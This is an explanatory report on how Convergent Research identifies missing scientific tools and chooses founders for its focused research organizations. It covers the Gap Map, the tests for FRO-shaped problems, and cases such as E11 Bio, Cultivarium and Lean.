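# How Convergent Research finds and prepares leaders for focused research organizations

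## Focused research organizations and Convergent Research

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit that operates like a start-up for a fixed number of years and builds one tool, dataset or platform for a whole scientific field. Adam Marblestone, a biophysicist, and Anastasia Gamick, who had worked in operations at technology companies, founded Convergent Research in 2021 to create FROs. Convergent, a US nonprofit, looks for tools that a field lacks, finds people who could build them and donors who might fund them, and stays involved after each FRO launches.

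*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick's autumn 2025 account of Convergent's first four years, starts with the example of DNA sequencing. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million DNA base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, and the early developers had not foreseen many of the uses that followed. Marblestone and Gamick attribute the fall to a fortunate mix of the government-funded Human Genome Project, academic discovery and industrial innovation. They argue that many fields still have smaller gaps like the one cheap sequencing filled, and that the scientific system has no regular way of finding and closing them. An FRO is a deliberate attempt to close one such gap. E11 Bio, for instance, is building an imaging system that would cut the cost of mapping a brain's wiring a hundredfold.

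### Working limits

When Convergent launched its first FROs, Marblestone and Gamick write, it looked for projects that a team of 10 to 30 full-time employees could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. Other documents draw the lines a little differently. The first published definition, by Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, had $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years, which they put at roughly ten times a typical academic grant. Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK*, from 2025, told applicants to plan for three to five years and £10 million to £14 million. And ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) reports that one of the two British FROs, Echo Labs, started with an award of only £7 million. (ARIA is the Advanced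 Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder.)

The numbers are ranges to plan around, and a project can fall a little outside them and still count as a focused research organization. Sam Rodriques, who worked out the idea with Marblestone, says in an interview in the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* that the organization's form should follow from its mission, and that it is fine if the mission takes three years or seven. The documents all describe one as having a dedicated chief executive, a full-time core staff in one organization, a definite thing to build and an end date.

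An FRO has to build a public good, which here means a tool, dataset or method that others may use freely and that no investor would pay for in full. Convergent Research's FAQ page, *Get involved*, lists open datasets and protocols, reagents, research papers and training workshops as examples of what an FRO might produce. An FRO may also license its technology to companies or spin off new ones, but academics and nonprofits always keep free use of it for research.

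The team and its donors use milestones to judge whether the work is on course. Convergent at first modelled these on the contracts of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research funder that writes numerical goals into its agreements. Marblestone and Gamick report that goals fixed years ahead often turned out to be the wrong ones. They now advise a fixed long-term aim, near-term goals that the team revises several times a year, and a few go/no-go points at which the team checks whether the project's premise still holds and may abandon the project.

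The end date has two justifications. Rodriques and Marblestone argued in 2020 that it prevents "mission creep and organizational aging", and they would have allowed renewal only in exceptional cases. In the Hertz Foundation's *Science Philanthropy* (2023), Marblestone added that a time-limited project requires a smaller commitment from a philanthropist than endowing an institute. Because of the end date, each FRO has to plan early for what will take over its product, which could be a permanent foundation, a state-supported service, a company or something in between.

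### Why existing institutions leave the gap

University labs are good at open-ended discovery, and their members advance through publications and grants that reward individual creativity. Much of the work of building a reliable instrument or a very large dataset is not publishable. It may also require many engineers at industry wages, whom a lab built around trainees can seldom hire. Convergent says a common mistake is to propose doing what a lab already does but with more money, since a project that an academic lab can readily do should stay there.

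An FRO is structured most like a start-up, and the UK call compares it to a technology company at about its first large round of investment. But an FRO answers to funders and has no shareholders, so it can let anyone use its product freely. A start-up's investors need it to capture value from what it makes, which is hard to do with a free tool. An FRO also lacks the usual signs that a start-up is doing well, such as another funding round, more users or growing revenue, which is one reason milestones have given Convergent so much trouble. Convergent advises starting a company when one could do the job without badly distorting the project's purpose, because there is far more venture capital than philanthropic money for science.

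ARPA-style programmes, which are modelled on DARPA, are more similar to FROs. A programme manager picks an ambitious technical goal and funds many existing groups to work on parts of it. But those groups stay at their universities and companies, each with its own sub-project and its employer's incentives, whereas an FRO hires everyone into one new organization to work on one project. Rodriques and Marblestone suggested that some FROs might grow out of an ARPA-style programme as its second stage.

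National laboratories and large agencies do build expensive shared equipment, but Convergent complains that they respond slowly to new opportunities. It also says that launching a project inside one requires persuading a large bureaucracy, which most teams with a good idea cannot do.

Convergent uses the phrase "FRO-shaped problem" for a bottleneck that needs a coordinated engineering team, has a finite goal, yields a public good, and doesn't suit a university lab, a company or an existing agency. This excludes some attractive ideas. Twenty excellent researchers pursuing their own questions in one building would not be an FRO, because their work needs no common plan. A direct attempt to solve the most famous problem in a field may not be one either. Convergent thinks many of the best candidates are unglamorous tools that people underrate.

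This argument is based on incentives, not on a trial of the same project under two kinds of institution, and the people who make it also invented the model. Rodriques told the Federation of American Scientists that the FRO model is "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

### Where the idea came from

The idea began with brain mapping. In 2014, Marblestone joined Ed Boyden's lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a research scientist. Rodriques and Andrew Payne were doctoral students there. According to MIT (2025), their attempts to start large brain-mapping projects persuaded them that almost nobody supported medium-sized engineering teams to build scientific infrastructure. Rodriques argued in the last chapter of his 2019 thesis for a new structure, like a company but nonprofit and devoted to science.

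In 2020 Marblestone took a fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization in Washington, and worked there with Tom Kalil, a former White House technology official. He interviewed scientists in dozens of fields besides neuroscience and heard about the same gap. He and Rodriques also asked other holders of the Hertz Fellowship, an award for doctoral students in science. Marblestone concluded from their answers that researchers who expect no funding for a project cannot spare the time to develop the proposal. If that is right, a funder who waits for good proposals of this kind will see few of them. But Marblestone sought out these Hertz fellows because he knew they were ambitious, so their answers are better evidence that such projects exist than of how common they are.

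Rodriques and Marblestone published their white paper on 24 September 2020 through the Day One Project, the Federation's series of proposals for the next US administration. They wanted the government to create 16 FROs over four years for roughly $1 billion. Philanthropists acted before the government did. An essay by the two men helped attract donors, and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organization of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced Convergent as the first initiative of a new network. (According to MIT, Kalil launched Convergent with Marblestone and Gamick, but Marblestone and Gamick name only themselves as founders.) The first two FROs followed in 2021: E11 Bio, which Payne leads, and Cultivarium, which makes little-studied microbes easier to use in synthetic biology.

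In late 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a pilot program worth up to $1 billion for independent research organizations. The Federation of American Scientists described these organizations as the first FRO-like bodies funded mainly by the federal government.

### What Convergent does itself

Well before an FRO exists, Convergent's staff study what a field lacks and how someone could build it. They do this through structured interviews, workshops and commissioned papers, a process they call roadmapping, and some of the results appear in a public database called the Gap Map. Convergent also takes unsolicited ideas. When an idea looks promising, Convergent works with a founding team of one to three people who develop the proposal and commit to running the FRO. It helps them turn the idea into a full plan and introduces them to donors.

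Convergent relies on donors to fund FROs rather than using its own money. Donors sometimes do this through an anchor gift to Convergent for a particular new organization.

After launch, Convergent plays what Marblestone and Gamick call a "mission control" role. It deals with funders on the FRO's behalf, helps transfer technology to users, provides some central human-resources services and sits on FRO boards. The FRO and its chief executive do the technical work, hire staff and look for users. The FRO is not completely independent, however, as Convergent Research's *About us* describes its FROs as subsidiaries. Marblestone and Gamick say that Convergent holds teams to their most critical milestones and guides changes in an executive team when necessary. These arrangements may differ for British FROs, since Convergent warned applicants that those FROs would have different legal and operational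 structures from the American ones.

### Size and leadership

In early 2025 Convergent counted eight public FROs, with two more in preparation, and by June of that year MIT put the total at ten. Two British FROs, Echo Labs and Meridial, launched on 21 April 2026, according to a press release from Convergent Research (2026). In an article of 30 April, ARIA counted ten FROs in the United States and described these two as the first outside the country. Echo Labs is building tools to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems, and Meridial is building a microscope platform for tracking connections between neurons in living animals. A few FROs exist outside Convergent's portfolio, including Bind Research in Britain, but in autumn 2025 Marblestone and Gamick knew of no other organization dedicated to creating them.

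Convergent reports almost $400 million in funding since 2021 from more than 30 individuals and institutions. Divided among ten to twelve organizations, that is at most $33 million to $40 million each, well within the intended range. The true average is probably lower, because donors can also give to Convergent's searches.

Before the two founded Convergent Research, Marblestone was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and chief strategy officer of Kernel, a brain-computer interface company, according to Convergent Research's *Adam Marblestone*. Gamick was the first operations hire at Neuralink, another brain-computer interface company, and led the expansion of COVID-19 test production at Curative in the first weeks of the pandemic, according to Convergent Research's *Anastasia Gamick*.

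On 2 November 2026, Convergent Research announced that Marblestone would step down as chief executive and become a strategic adviser on 1 December. Convergent did not name a successor in the notice on its home page. Gamick, formerly chief operating officer, had become president by April 2026. Most of what Convergent has published about its methods dates from Marblestone's five years in charge, and a new chief executive may change some of those methods.

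### From gap to launch

In the United States a project usually passes through these stages:

1. Convergent's staff study a field and identify a missing capability, or a scientist sends in an idea.
2. The proposers write a few pages. Staff read them, consult specialists and go back to the proposers with questions.
3. Convergent checks whether any donor in its network might be interested. Without enough interest the idea goes no further for the time being.
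4. The founding team writes a long technical proposal with milestones and a plan for getting the results into use, and outside experts review it.
5. An anchor funder, the donor or agency whose large commitment lets an FRO start, agrees to pay, and other donors may join.
6. The FRO launches, hires its staff and works through its milestones. In its later years it hands its product on.

Because the donor comes early in this sequence, a technically sound idea can stall at the third stage, before anyone has worked out the plan in detail. In the British programme, by contrast, ARIA had already chosen the broad areas, and Convergent expected from the outset to fund one or two FROs. The teams that entered the six-month founder residency were therefore competing for funding that was expected before they wrote their full proposals.

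## How Convergent looks for missing tools and data

In principle, Convergent looks for a problem before it looks for a person. Convergent Research's *Launching Convergent's Substack* (2025) justifies this order by arguing that missing technologies, rather than a lack of talent, hold science back. Anyone who believes this would expect capable people to come forward once there is a good project to join.

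### The tech tree

Convergent pictures progress as a "tech tree", the diagram in many strategy games that shows which inventions a player needs before others become available. A few basic capabilities form the trunk, and increasingly specialized inventions form the branches. Marblestone and Gamick write that people mostly notice the tips of the branches, such as new medicines and powerful computers. Tracing an invention back towards the trunk reveals the capabilities that made it possible, along with many other inventions that depend on them. Convergent looks for places near the trunk where progress has stopped because nobody has built the necessary tool or dataset.

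The main reason to work near the trunk is that the same money can do far more there. One $30 million tool might improve a single product, while another that cost the same might let several fields run experiments that are now impossible. Marblestone (2025), in *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping*, compares the choice to knocking over dominoes, and cares more about how many others will fall than about how novel or interesting the first one is. Projects that bring a laboratory result to market are near the tip of one branch, so Convergent leaves them to others.

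Someone still has to decide in advance how fundamental a capability is, which Marblestone treats as a matter of judgment. The unforeseen uses of DNA sequencing support spending money on general tools, but they also mean that a list of expected uses is weak evidence of a tool's importance. A field may also find a way around a bottleneck, making a tool built to remove it much less valuable.

### Ideas that scientists do not write down

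The scientists who know best what their field lacks have little reason to describe it. Marblestone's guide to roadmapping expands on what he had concluded from the Hertz fellows' answers. A neuroscientist may wonder why nobody can yet map all the wiring of a mouse brain, but cannot pursue the question within a normal grant cycle. Journal reviewers discourage speculation about the future. Scientists who do write roadmaps often do so as a labour of love, after finishing the work their grants require. Marblestone thinks this does lasting harm, because researchers get used to thinking only of projects the size of the most common grants.

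Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu, who study how science is organized, use the term "intellectual dark matter" for ideas that would otherwise stay hidden. Convergent looks for these ideas by adapting what Nielsen and Qiu call a detector-and-predictor model. According to Marblestone and Gamick, Convergent's staff ask scientists in many fields about bottlenecks and projects that might remove them, which is presumably the detecting part. They also try to anticipate how a finished tool would reach its users, which seems to be the predicting part. They then discard any project that an existing institution could carry out.

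Convergent can't find missing tools and data if scientists don't take its questions seriously. Marblestone and Gamick say that without a credible offer of support, it often makes no sense for a scientist to take time from experiments and papers to sketch such a project. Convergent therefore talks to funders while it is questioning scientists. When it and ARIA invited proposals in Britain with the prospect of funding, they received nearly 100 applications. This fits the argument, although nobody ran a similar call without funding for comparison. Marblestone also told the Federation of American Scientists that FROs have "arguably" given scientists more incentive to imagine and plan larger projects, but this is his impression of an effect he set out to produce.

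### Interviews, workshops and commissioned papers

Interviews are Convergent's oldest method, going back to Marblestone's conversations across dozens of fields in 2020. Staff now ask scientists what tool would unblock their entire field and what open dataset would transform it, according to Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology*. They also ask which constraints limit present work, whether anyone could bypass them, and what the scientist would attempt if money and coordination were no obstacle. Most scientists focus on their own next result and seldom hear such questions. The answers came from more fields than Marblestone had expected. He told MIT that Convergent had received proposals from climate research, materials science and chemistry as well as biology.

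For workshops, Marblestone recommends inviting people who know a field well and are frustrated by its limits, along with some newcomers who have not yet absorbed its assumptions. Because the problems usually cross disciplines, participants begin by explaining their terms and the state of their fields to each other. A few give deliberately risky opening talks so that the others feel free to speculate. A leader with broad knowledge then divides the problem into parts, has each participant write about the parts they know, and edits the pieces into one document. Marblestone does not want consensus, and the document may contain a route that no single participant could have described in full, or even believes in.

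Marblestone suggests choosing topics on which specialists agree that success would be transformative but disagree about whether it is feasible soon. The goal should also be precise. "Working on Alzheimer's" is too broad to keep a group focused, but a goal such as mapping every connection in a mouse brain for a large but reasonable sum lets people calculate the physical limits of each possible method and look for ways around them. More than a decade ago, Marblestone worked on a similar roadmap for recording neural activity across a whole mouse brain. The approach works best where the physics is well understood. He concedes that a roadmap to human-level play at Go or Atari games would have been hard to write in advance, because nobody knew what a solution would need.

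Other kinds of roadmap need less physics. A landscape analysis lists who is working in an area, what they are trying and what they assume, to show what nobody is doing. Marblestone notes that AI tools are making the literature search for this much easier, but he still thinks candid conversations with the researchers are better. A pipeline analysis breaks a process such as drug development into stages and records the time, cost and output of each. An opportunity analysis estimates what a funder would gain from supporting one more project.

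Convergent hires fellows to do some of this work, commissions roadmaps from outside specialists and runs competitions for white papers. It published a roadmap for clinical metagenomic sequencing in September 2023. This technique reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample, so it can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. In April 2024 Convergent published the report of a workshop on solid-state sources of far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that might disinfect the air in occupied rooms.

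Convergent Research tells donors that about $60,000 will pay for a workshop and a white paper on an area of their choice. That is 0.3% of $20 million, the low end of Convergent's usual budget range for an FRO, so it can afford many searches that lead nowhere. But because donors choose the areas, Convergent will probably search hardest in fields that already interest wealthy people.

Marblestone's example of a roadmap that led to an FRO is a 2018 paper by Harrison Specht and Nikolai Slavov. Single-cell mass spectrometry identifies and measures the proteins in one cell, and they had specific ideas for making it more sensitive and much faster. The paper led to the founding of the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, one of Convergent's FROs. It appeared three years before Convergent existed, so although it is evidence that a written technical plan can lead to an FRO, it doesn't show that Convergent's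 workshops or interviews elicit such plans. Marblestone also mentions the Human Genome Project, which came out of meetings at Cold Spring Harbor in the 1980s, and the US BRAIN Initiative, which came out of a gathering in 2011. Both were far larger than an FRO, and he picked them because they succeeded.

### The Gap Map

Convergent published some of what it had learned as the Gap Map on 15 April 2025. Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0* has three kinds of entry. An R&D gap is a missing capability that holds back research in a field. Foundational capabilities, listed under each gap, are the tools, technologies or datasets that could fill it. Resources, listed under each capability, include organizations already at work, funding programmes, papers, patents and sometimes named individuals. According to Convergent Research's *About*, the map covers 20 fields and draws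 on hundreds of conversations. In May 2026 it listed about 365 capabilities. Anyone can download the data and reuse it under a permissive licence.

The entries on brain mapping show how the levels connect. Convergent Research's *Neuroscience* has four gaps:

- Most of the brain's wiring is unmapped.
- Large parts of the living human brain are hard to observe or influence.
- Laboratory models often fail to capture human brain function.
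- Researchers cannot easily follow large networks of single neurons in real time.

In its entry on the first of these gaps, *Most Brain Circuitry is Still Invisible*, Convergent says that current methods are too expensive and do not scale, which makes many brain disorders harder to diagnose and treat. It credits three US National Institutes of Health projects with important work on the problem, including a cell atlas and a network for mapping connections.

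Three capabilities might fill the gap. One would combine X-ray imaging with expansion microscopy, in which researchers physically enlarge tissue before imaging it. Another would improve the detectors in electron microscopes. The third would map the brain's wiring cell by cell, at scale, and also record which molecules are present. Convergent Research's *Scalable, Anatomically and Molecularly Dense Brain Mapping Technology* lists four resources for the third capability, including a study of the mouse visual cortex and a paper on mapping synapses at high throughput.

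E11 Bio is building almost exactly this third capability. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* describes technology that labels cells with protein barcodes, images them with advanced microscopes and uses machine learning to reconstruct the circuits. But E11 Bio started in 2021, four years before the Gap Map appeared. The map also has an entry for making new microbes usable in synthetic biology, which is Cultivarium's job, and one for an ultrasound interface to the whole brain, which closely matches the work of another Convergent FRO, Forest Neurotech. Some of the map therefore records choices Convergent had already made, so these matches can't show that the map is good for finding new projects.

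Some entries contain much less. Convergent Research's *Fragile Supply Chains and Lack of Backup for Critical Infrastructure* consists of one sentence about the gap and two capabilities, including a "Civilization Reboot Toolkit" for restoring essential infrastructure after a widespread failure. It has no information on what the toolkit would contain, who would build it or what it might cost. The map also lists experiments on low-energy nuclear reactions, which Convergent calls "highly speculative", and cryosleep for interstellar travel. Convergent warns that the map is neither comprehensive nor ranked, and hopes to add information on urgency and impact later. For now, the map is more useful for starting a conversation or a workshop than for deciding what to fund.

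### How many such problems there may be

Marblestone and Gamick estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 missing capabilities would yield problems suited to a focused research organization. They attribute the figure to "early road-mapping work" and do not explain how they counted.

The figure of 100 to 200 is at least compatible with the Gap Map, since it would be between about a quarter and just over half of the capabilities there. Many of the rest plainly do not need an FRO. Some are policies, such as progressive taxes on revenue from AI, and some are changes in how funders make grants. But any count depends on how finely one divides the problems. At least eight of the map's capabilities are ways of making computers use less energy, including reversible logic, superconducting circuits and chips modelled on the brain, and these could be counted as a single problem.

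Even the lower figure, 100 FROs, is far beyond Convergent's means. At $20 million to $50 million each, they would cost $2 billion to $5 billion, and Convergent has raised almost $400 million. It has launched about a dozen in five years, and at that pace 100 would take about four decades. Marblestone and Gamick conclude that other organizations and governments will have to launch FROs too. The missing method matters because the estimate is also an argument for more funding.

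### Testing whether a problem is FRO-shaped

The definition of an FRO-shaped problem gives four tests, and Marblestone and Gamick's account adds a fifth:

1. The work needs a coordinated team that includes engineers.
2. The goal is finite.
3. The result is a public good.
4. No university lab, company or existing agency could do the job without badly distorting it.
5. The result would let other people run new kinds of experiment or build new technologies.

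The fifth test connects the other four to the tech tree. To apply it, Convergent Research asks exactly how researchers would use the product. It says this question takes up much of its review of full proposals.

Convergent also describes four kinds of proposal that nearly qualify but fail. One is a request for more money to do what a lab already does, which fails the fourth test because the lab can keep doing that work. Whether a project suits an FRO depends more on the type of work than on the subject. In Specht and Slavov's case, single-cell proteomics is an ordinary topic for a university, but improving the measurements by orders of magnitude became a job for an FRO.

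The proposal to gather 20 star researchers in one place fails the first two tests because nobody could say when the organization had finished without a shared product.

A start-up idea with nonprofit funding usually fails the fourth test and sometimes the third. The fourth is the hardest to judge because it requires guessing what investors would demand. A company might sell an instrument to drug manufacturers and give academics a cheaper, limited version. Whether that would "severely" curtail the project's purpose, to use Convergent's word, depends on how many researchers need the full version and what they could pay. Convergent exists to create FROs, so its advice to start a company where possible is more credible than advice that would bring it more applicants.

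A project that directly tackles the greatest challenge in a field, by contrast, might pass the first four tests. A coordinated team could spend five years on a famous problem that no other institution would fund, and publish everything. But solving the problem might not help anybody else do new work, in which case the project would fail the fifth test. It may well fail the second too, if nobody knows how long a solution would take.

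One project Convergent accepted is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs so that a computer checks every step. Marblestone and Gamick say they had a hunch that better infrastructure for mathematics would have wide effects, because so much other science depends on mathematics. Early in their roadmapping, they identified Lean as a way for mathematicians to trust one another's proofs. They say it "turned out" later to be useful for checking proofs written by AI, which has since become a large part of its appeal.

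According to Lean FRO, Leonardo de Moura, a specialist in automated reasoning, created the Lean language in July 2013. By late 2021, its users had made more than 10,000 contributions to a shared library of checked mathematics, and their online forum had over 5,000 members. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the FRO in July 2023. Convergent had therefore found a tool that people already wanted, so the fifth test required much less guesswork.

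Lean easily passes the first and third tests. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* lists aims such as handling proofs of a million lines, better documentation and more automation. These all call for engineers, and the results are shared infrastructure that any mathematician can use. The second test is less clear, because the FRO has a five-year mission but a programming language needs maintenance for as long as people use it. The FRO can still finish making Lean self-sustaining, which Convergent includes in the mission.

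The fourth test is the most debatable for Lean, because the language had grown for a decade without an FRO. Its fourth version was officially released only two months after the FRO began, so most of the work on that version must have been done outside the FRO. The best argument for an FRO is that the earlier arrangements were enough to create Lean but not to pay a full-time team for years of unglamorous improvements. That is plausible, but we can't compare Lean's progress with what would have happened without an FRO. Marblestone and Gamick also gave their account after Lean had succeeded, and one success is weak evidence of how often their hunches are right.

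### Ideas ruled out as too risky

A project can pass all five tests and still be dangerous. Convergent Research says it regularly consults experts on specific risks and has ruled out three or four potential FROs, for reasons such as the risk of too much harm alongside the benefits. It does not name them or say how it weighs harm against benefit, so outsiders can't judge whether it ruled out the right projects.

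Convergent Research includes some risky capabilities in its Gap Map, with warnings attached. Next to a proposal for cheaper synthesis of long DNA strands, it writes that security measures should govern any implementation, including screening of orders and hardware locks on the machines. In an entry on synthetic genetic polymers, it warns against making mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. It also notes that decentralized training of large AI models, which would widen access to them, would make them harder to control. These warnings don't restrain anyone, and Convergent's real power to stop a project is that it can decline to develop it or introduce it to donors.

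### Blind spots and missing founders

A map drawn by experts is likely to have their blind spots. Specialists may not think to list a tool that their whole field has learned to do without, and Convergent hears mainly from people it knows or who know about it. It acknowledges that the Gap Map reflects how people in its own "ecosystem" see science. The 38 outside contributors it thanks include Kalil, who helped develop the FRO idea, and Nielsen, whose model Convergent adapted. Convergent also says its first FROs were mainly in biology because its staff at the time knew biology, so staff expertise probably still has some influence on which gaps it finds.

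Convergent's best defence is that it draws on more than one group of experts. It brings newcomers and people from neighbouring fields into workshops, keeps an open form for ideas, and lets anyone suggest a new gap or correct an old one. Its staff can also notice when several fields lack the same tool or data, which a specialist in one of them would easily miss. These measures should help, but only if outsiders contribute and staff act on what they send.

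The other part of the objection is that finding a gap does not identify anyone to fill it. The Gap Map sometimes lists people who want to start a project, but it mostly describes work that somebody ought to do.

Convergent often finds the problem and the person together. De Moura had spent ten years on Lean before he co-founded its FRO, and Payne had worked on brain mapping at MIT before he led E11 Bio. When staff hold an interview or workshop about a bottleneck, they also learn who understands it and who is impatient to fix it. This answers the objection for gaps that already have a determined advocate. For the others, Convergent has to recruit someone to work on a problem they did not choose, which would be a harder test of its claim that science has no shortage of talent.

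## Who gets chosen to lead

So far Convergent seems to have avoided that harder test. Most founders whose histories are public were already working on the problem their FRO now addresses, and several had a technical plan before Convergent existed.

### What Convergent asks for

In its 2025 UK call, Convergent Research described the founders it was looking for. Ideally, they would:

1. have identified a bottleneck whose removal would transform a field;
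2. have the outline of a plan for a coordinated system to remove it;
3. want to build and lead an organization to do the work;
4. bring unusual expertise, creativity and drive, even if they had no formal experience as entrepreneurs.

Convergent accepted single founders but strongly encouraged them to find a co-founder with complementary abilities. Every member of a team had to be equally committed, and the team had to lead the FRO full time if it won funding.

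The first two criteria exclude anyone who could run an organization but has no particular bottleneck in mind. Convergent was looking for people with their own plans, not leaders for projects it had already designed. It left some room for people without a plan. The call listed areas where an FRO might be useful, which Convergent hoped would encourage anyone who would be "excited to work on" one of them. Convergent also launched an online platform where potential applicants could find teammates, so a good manager could join a scientist who had an idea.

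Many able scientists may fail the second criterion. Megan Blewett, a member of Convergent's board, told the Hertz Foundation in 2023 that most academics struggle even to imagine what they would do with an FRO's money and staff.

Convergent justified its advice about co-founders by saying that teams with both technical and operational expertise had been "the most successful". This is weak evidence because Convergent's oldest FROs were little more than three years old at the time, and it didn't say whether success meant raising money, building the tool or getting people to use it. If most teams now follow the advice, there will also be few teams with only one kind of expertise to compare them with.

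"Entrepreneurial scientists" founded the American FROs, and full-time executives lead them, according to Convergent Research's *About Focused Research Organizations*. Marblestone described a looser arrangement in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Science is learning from start-ups* (2023). Each FRO had a chief executive or director who answered to the funders for its results. Some were mainly scientists, some had an operational background, and some had a mix of both. When a scientist led, a chief operating officer could help carry out the scientist's vision, and Convergent would coach the scientist in running an organization.

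### The founders' backgrounds

Convergent has backed people at very different career stages. Payne finished his doctorate at MIT in 2021, the year E11 Bio started. At MIT he invented ways to read DNA sequences inside intact cells and embryos, according to E11 Bio's *Andrew Payne*. De Moura worked at Microsoft Research for 17 years before co-founding Lean FRO, according to Convergent Research's *Leonardo de Moura*.

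The four founders of EvE Bio, which looks for the unintended targets of approved drugs, have almost the whole range of backgrounds between them. Convergent Research's *William Busa* describes his career as an academic at Johns Hopkins University, a biotechnology executive and a consultant. Jeff DiBerto had recently finished his doctorate, according to Convergent Research's *Jeff DiBerto*. Tom Helton, who has an MBA, had run a laboratory at a large drug company and managed a DARPA-funded research programme, according to Convergent Research's *Tom Helton*. Elaine Houskeeper had built data science teams at several start-ups. Convergent Research's *Elaine McVey Houskeeper* lists two degrees, a bachelor's in neuroscience and a master's in statistics. She is now EvE Bio's chief executive, so Convergent evidently doesn't insist on a doctorate.

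Co-founders often had a history together. Henry Lee and Nili Ostrov, who run Cultivarium, are a couple who met while working at Harvard. Both then became directors at a laboratory that handled COVID-19 tests for New York City, according to Convergent Research's *Henry Lee* and *Nili Ostrov*. Matt Long and Alicia Karspeck co-founded [C]Worthy, which builds software to measure how much carbon dioxide the ocean absorbs when people try to make it absorb more. According to [C]Worthy's *Our Team*, both had worked at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. Busa and Houskeeper had both worked at Becton Dickinson, a medical technology company. Sebastian Ullrich had contributed to Lean since 2015, according to Convergent Research's *Sebastian Ullrich*, eight years before he and de Moura founded its FRO. We can't tell from these cases whether strangers who meet on a teaming platform would work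 together as well.

The leaders of the first two FROs also came from labs where Marblestone had worked. Payne and Marblestone had both been in Boyden's lab, and Lee and Ostrov had worked in the Harvard lab of George Church, a geneticist who had supervised Marblestone's doctorate. A new organization with no reputation would naturally start with people it knows, but these earliest choices are poor evidence of how well Convergent can find leaders outside its own circle.

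The table covers ten of the twelve FROs that Convergent has launched. The other two are CHI-FRO, which is building computer models of the human mind, and Dragonfly, an astrophysics project, according to Convergent Research's *Focused Research Organizations*. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| FRO | Founder and previous post | Career stage | Co-founders and other leaders | Was the idea the founder's own before Convergent arrived? |
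|---|---|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio | Andrew Payne, doctoral researcher at MIT | New PhD | Jun Axup Penman, chief operating officer | Yes |
| Cultivarium | Henry Lee, director of genomics at a COVID-19 testing laboratory | Former postdoc with start-up experience | Nili Ostrov, chief scientific officer | Yes |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Harrison Specht and Nikolai Slavov, who wrote the 2018 technical plan | — | — | Yes |
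| Lean FRO | Leonardo de Moura, Microsoft Research and then Amazon Web Services | Senior industry researcher | Sebastian Ullrich, head of engineering | Yes, but Convergent suggested the FRO |
| [C]Worthy | Matt Long, scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research | Established researcher | Alicia Karspeck, research and operations; David Ho | Probably |
| EvE Bio | William Busa, consultant | Late career | Elaine Houskeeper, now chief executive; Tom Helton, operations; Jeff DiBerto, assay development | Unclear |
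| Forest Neurotech | Sumner Norman, researcher at Caltech | — | Tyson Aflalo, chief scientific officer; Will Biederman | Probably |
| Imprint | Victor Greiff, professor at the University of Oslo | Senior academic | Greiff is chief technology officer; Imprint advertised for a chief operating officer | Unclear |
| Echo Labs | Kaja Wasik, — | — | Tosca Tindall and Molly Blank | Yes, within areas ARIA had chosen |
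| Meridial | Mehmet Fisek, — | — | None named | Yes, within areas ARIA had chosen |

The two "probably" answers depend on different kinds of evidence. Forest Neurotech is based on Norman's research at Caltech into reading and influencing brain activity with ultrasound, according to Convergent Research's *Sumner Norman*, but Convergent may have helped him turn the technique into a plan for an organization. Long, Karspeck and Ho started [C]Worthy in 2022, according to [C]Worthy's *This Is CDR Ep. 81*. Long (2023) published the proposal under his own name the following May, in *A Focused Research Organization to Quantify Ocean Carbon*. Because it appeared after [C]Worthy started, the proposal confirms that he was the project's advocate, but not that he had thought of it before he met Convergent.

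The table includes only people Convergent chose, so it can't show which qualities predict success. Nearly 100 groups applied to the UK call and only five entered the residency. Most of the others may also have had a technical expert, a clear bottleneck and a willing co-founder. Meridial, whose only named founder is Fisek, received £14 million from ARIA, twice as much as Echo Labs, which has three named founders. A co-founder was evidently not essential, but finding out whether having one helps would require the rejected applications and several years of results.

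### Did the gap or the founder come first?

No leader in the table is a clear example of someone Convergent recruited to work on a problem that was new to them, but Cultivarium and Lean differ in who approached whom.

At Harvard, Lee studied *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium that divides in less than ten minutes, twice as fast as the standard laboratory microbe, *E. coli*. Almost nobody had the tools to work with it. After five years, Lee published the first methods for growing it, putting DNA into it and engineering it. He also produced its first complete genome. McCarty reports in *Inside the Laboratory for Extraordinary Microbes* that Lee and Ostrov then began to wonder whether they could do for other microbes in weeks or days what had taken Lee six and a half years. Lee told Fierce Biotech, in *Nonprofit Cultivarium nets $10M to build tools for researchers studying fungi*, that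 the two kept wishing somebody had already built the database or instrument they needed.

Cultivarium automates what Lee had done slowly by hand. A robot tries a microbe in hundreds of growth media, and a custom-built machine searches for the electrical settings that will get DNA into the microbe's cells. McCarty wrote in July 2024 that Lee had the idea for the nonprofit about a decade earlier. Marblestone and Rodriques had not yet proposed FROs then, so Lee presumably had in mind the technical goal and a free resource for scientists, not the exact organization he now runs. Lee had already identified the need, and Convergent offered a suitable structure and found donors.

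Convergent came closer to starting from a gap with Lean, because its roadmapping of mathematics had led it to the project. In autumn 2021, it contacted de Moura and Ullrich to ask whether they would like to turn Lean into a new type of nonprofit, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

By then Lean was prominent, and others had seen its promise too. In the summer, its users had checked a difficult new proof for the renowned mathematician Peter Scholze, and *Nature* had reported the result. A week before Convergent got in touch, the billionaire Charles Hoskinson had given Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre devoted to Lean. Convergent's distinctive suggestion was a full-time organization to develop the language itself.

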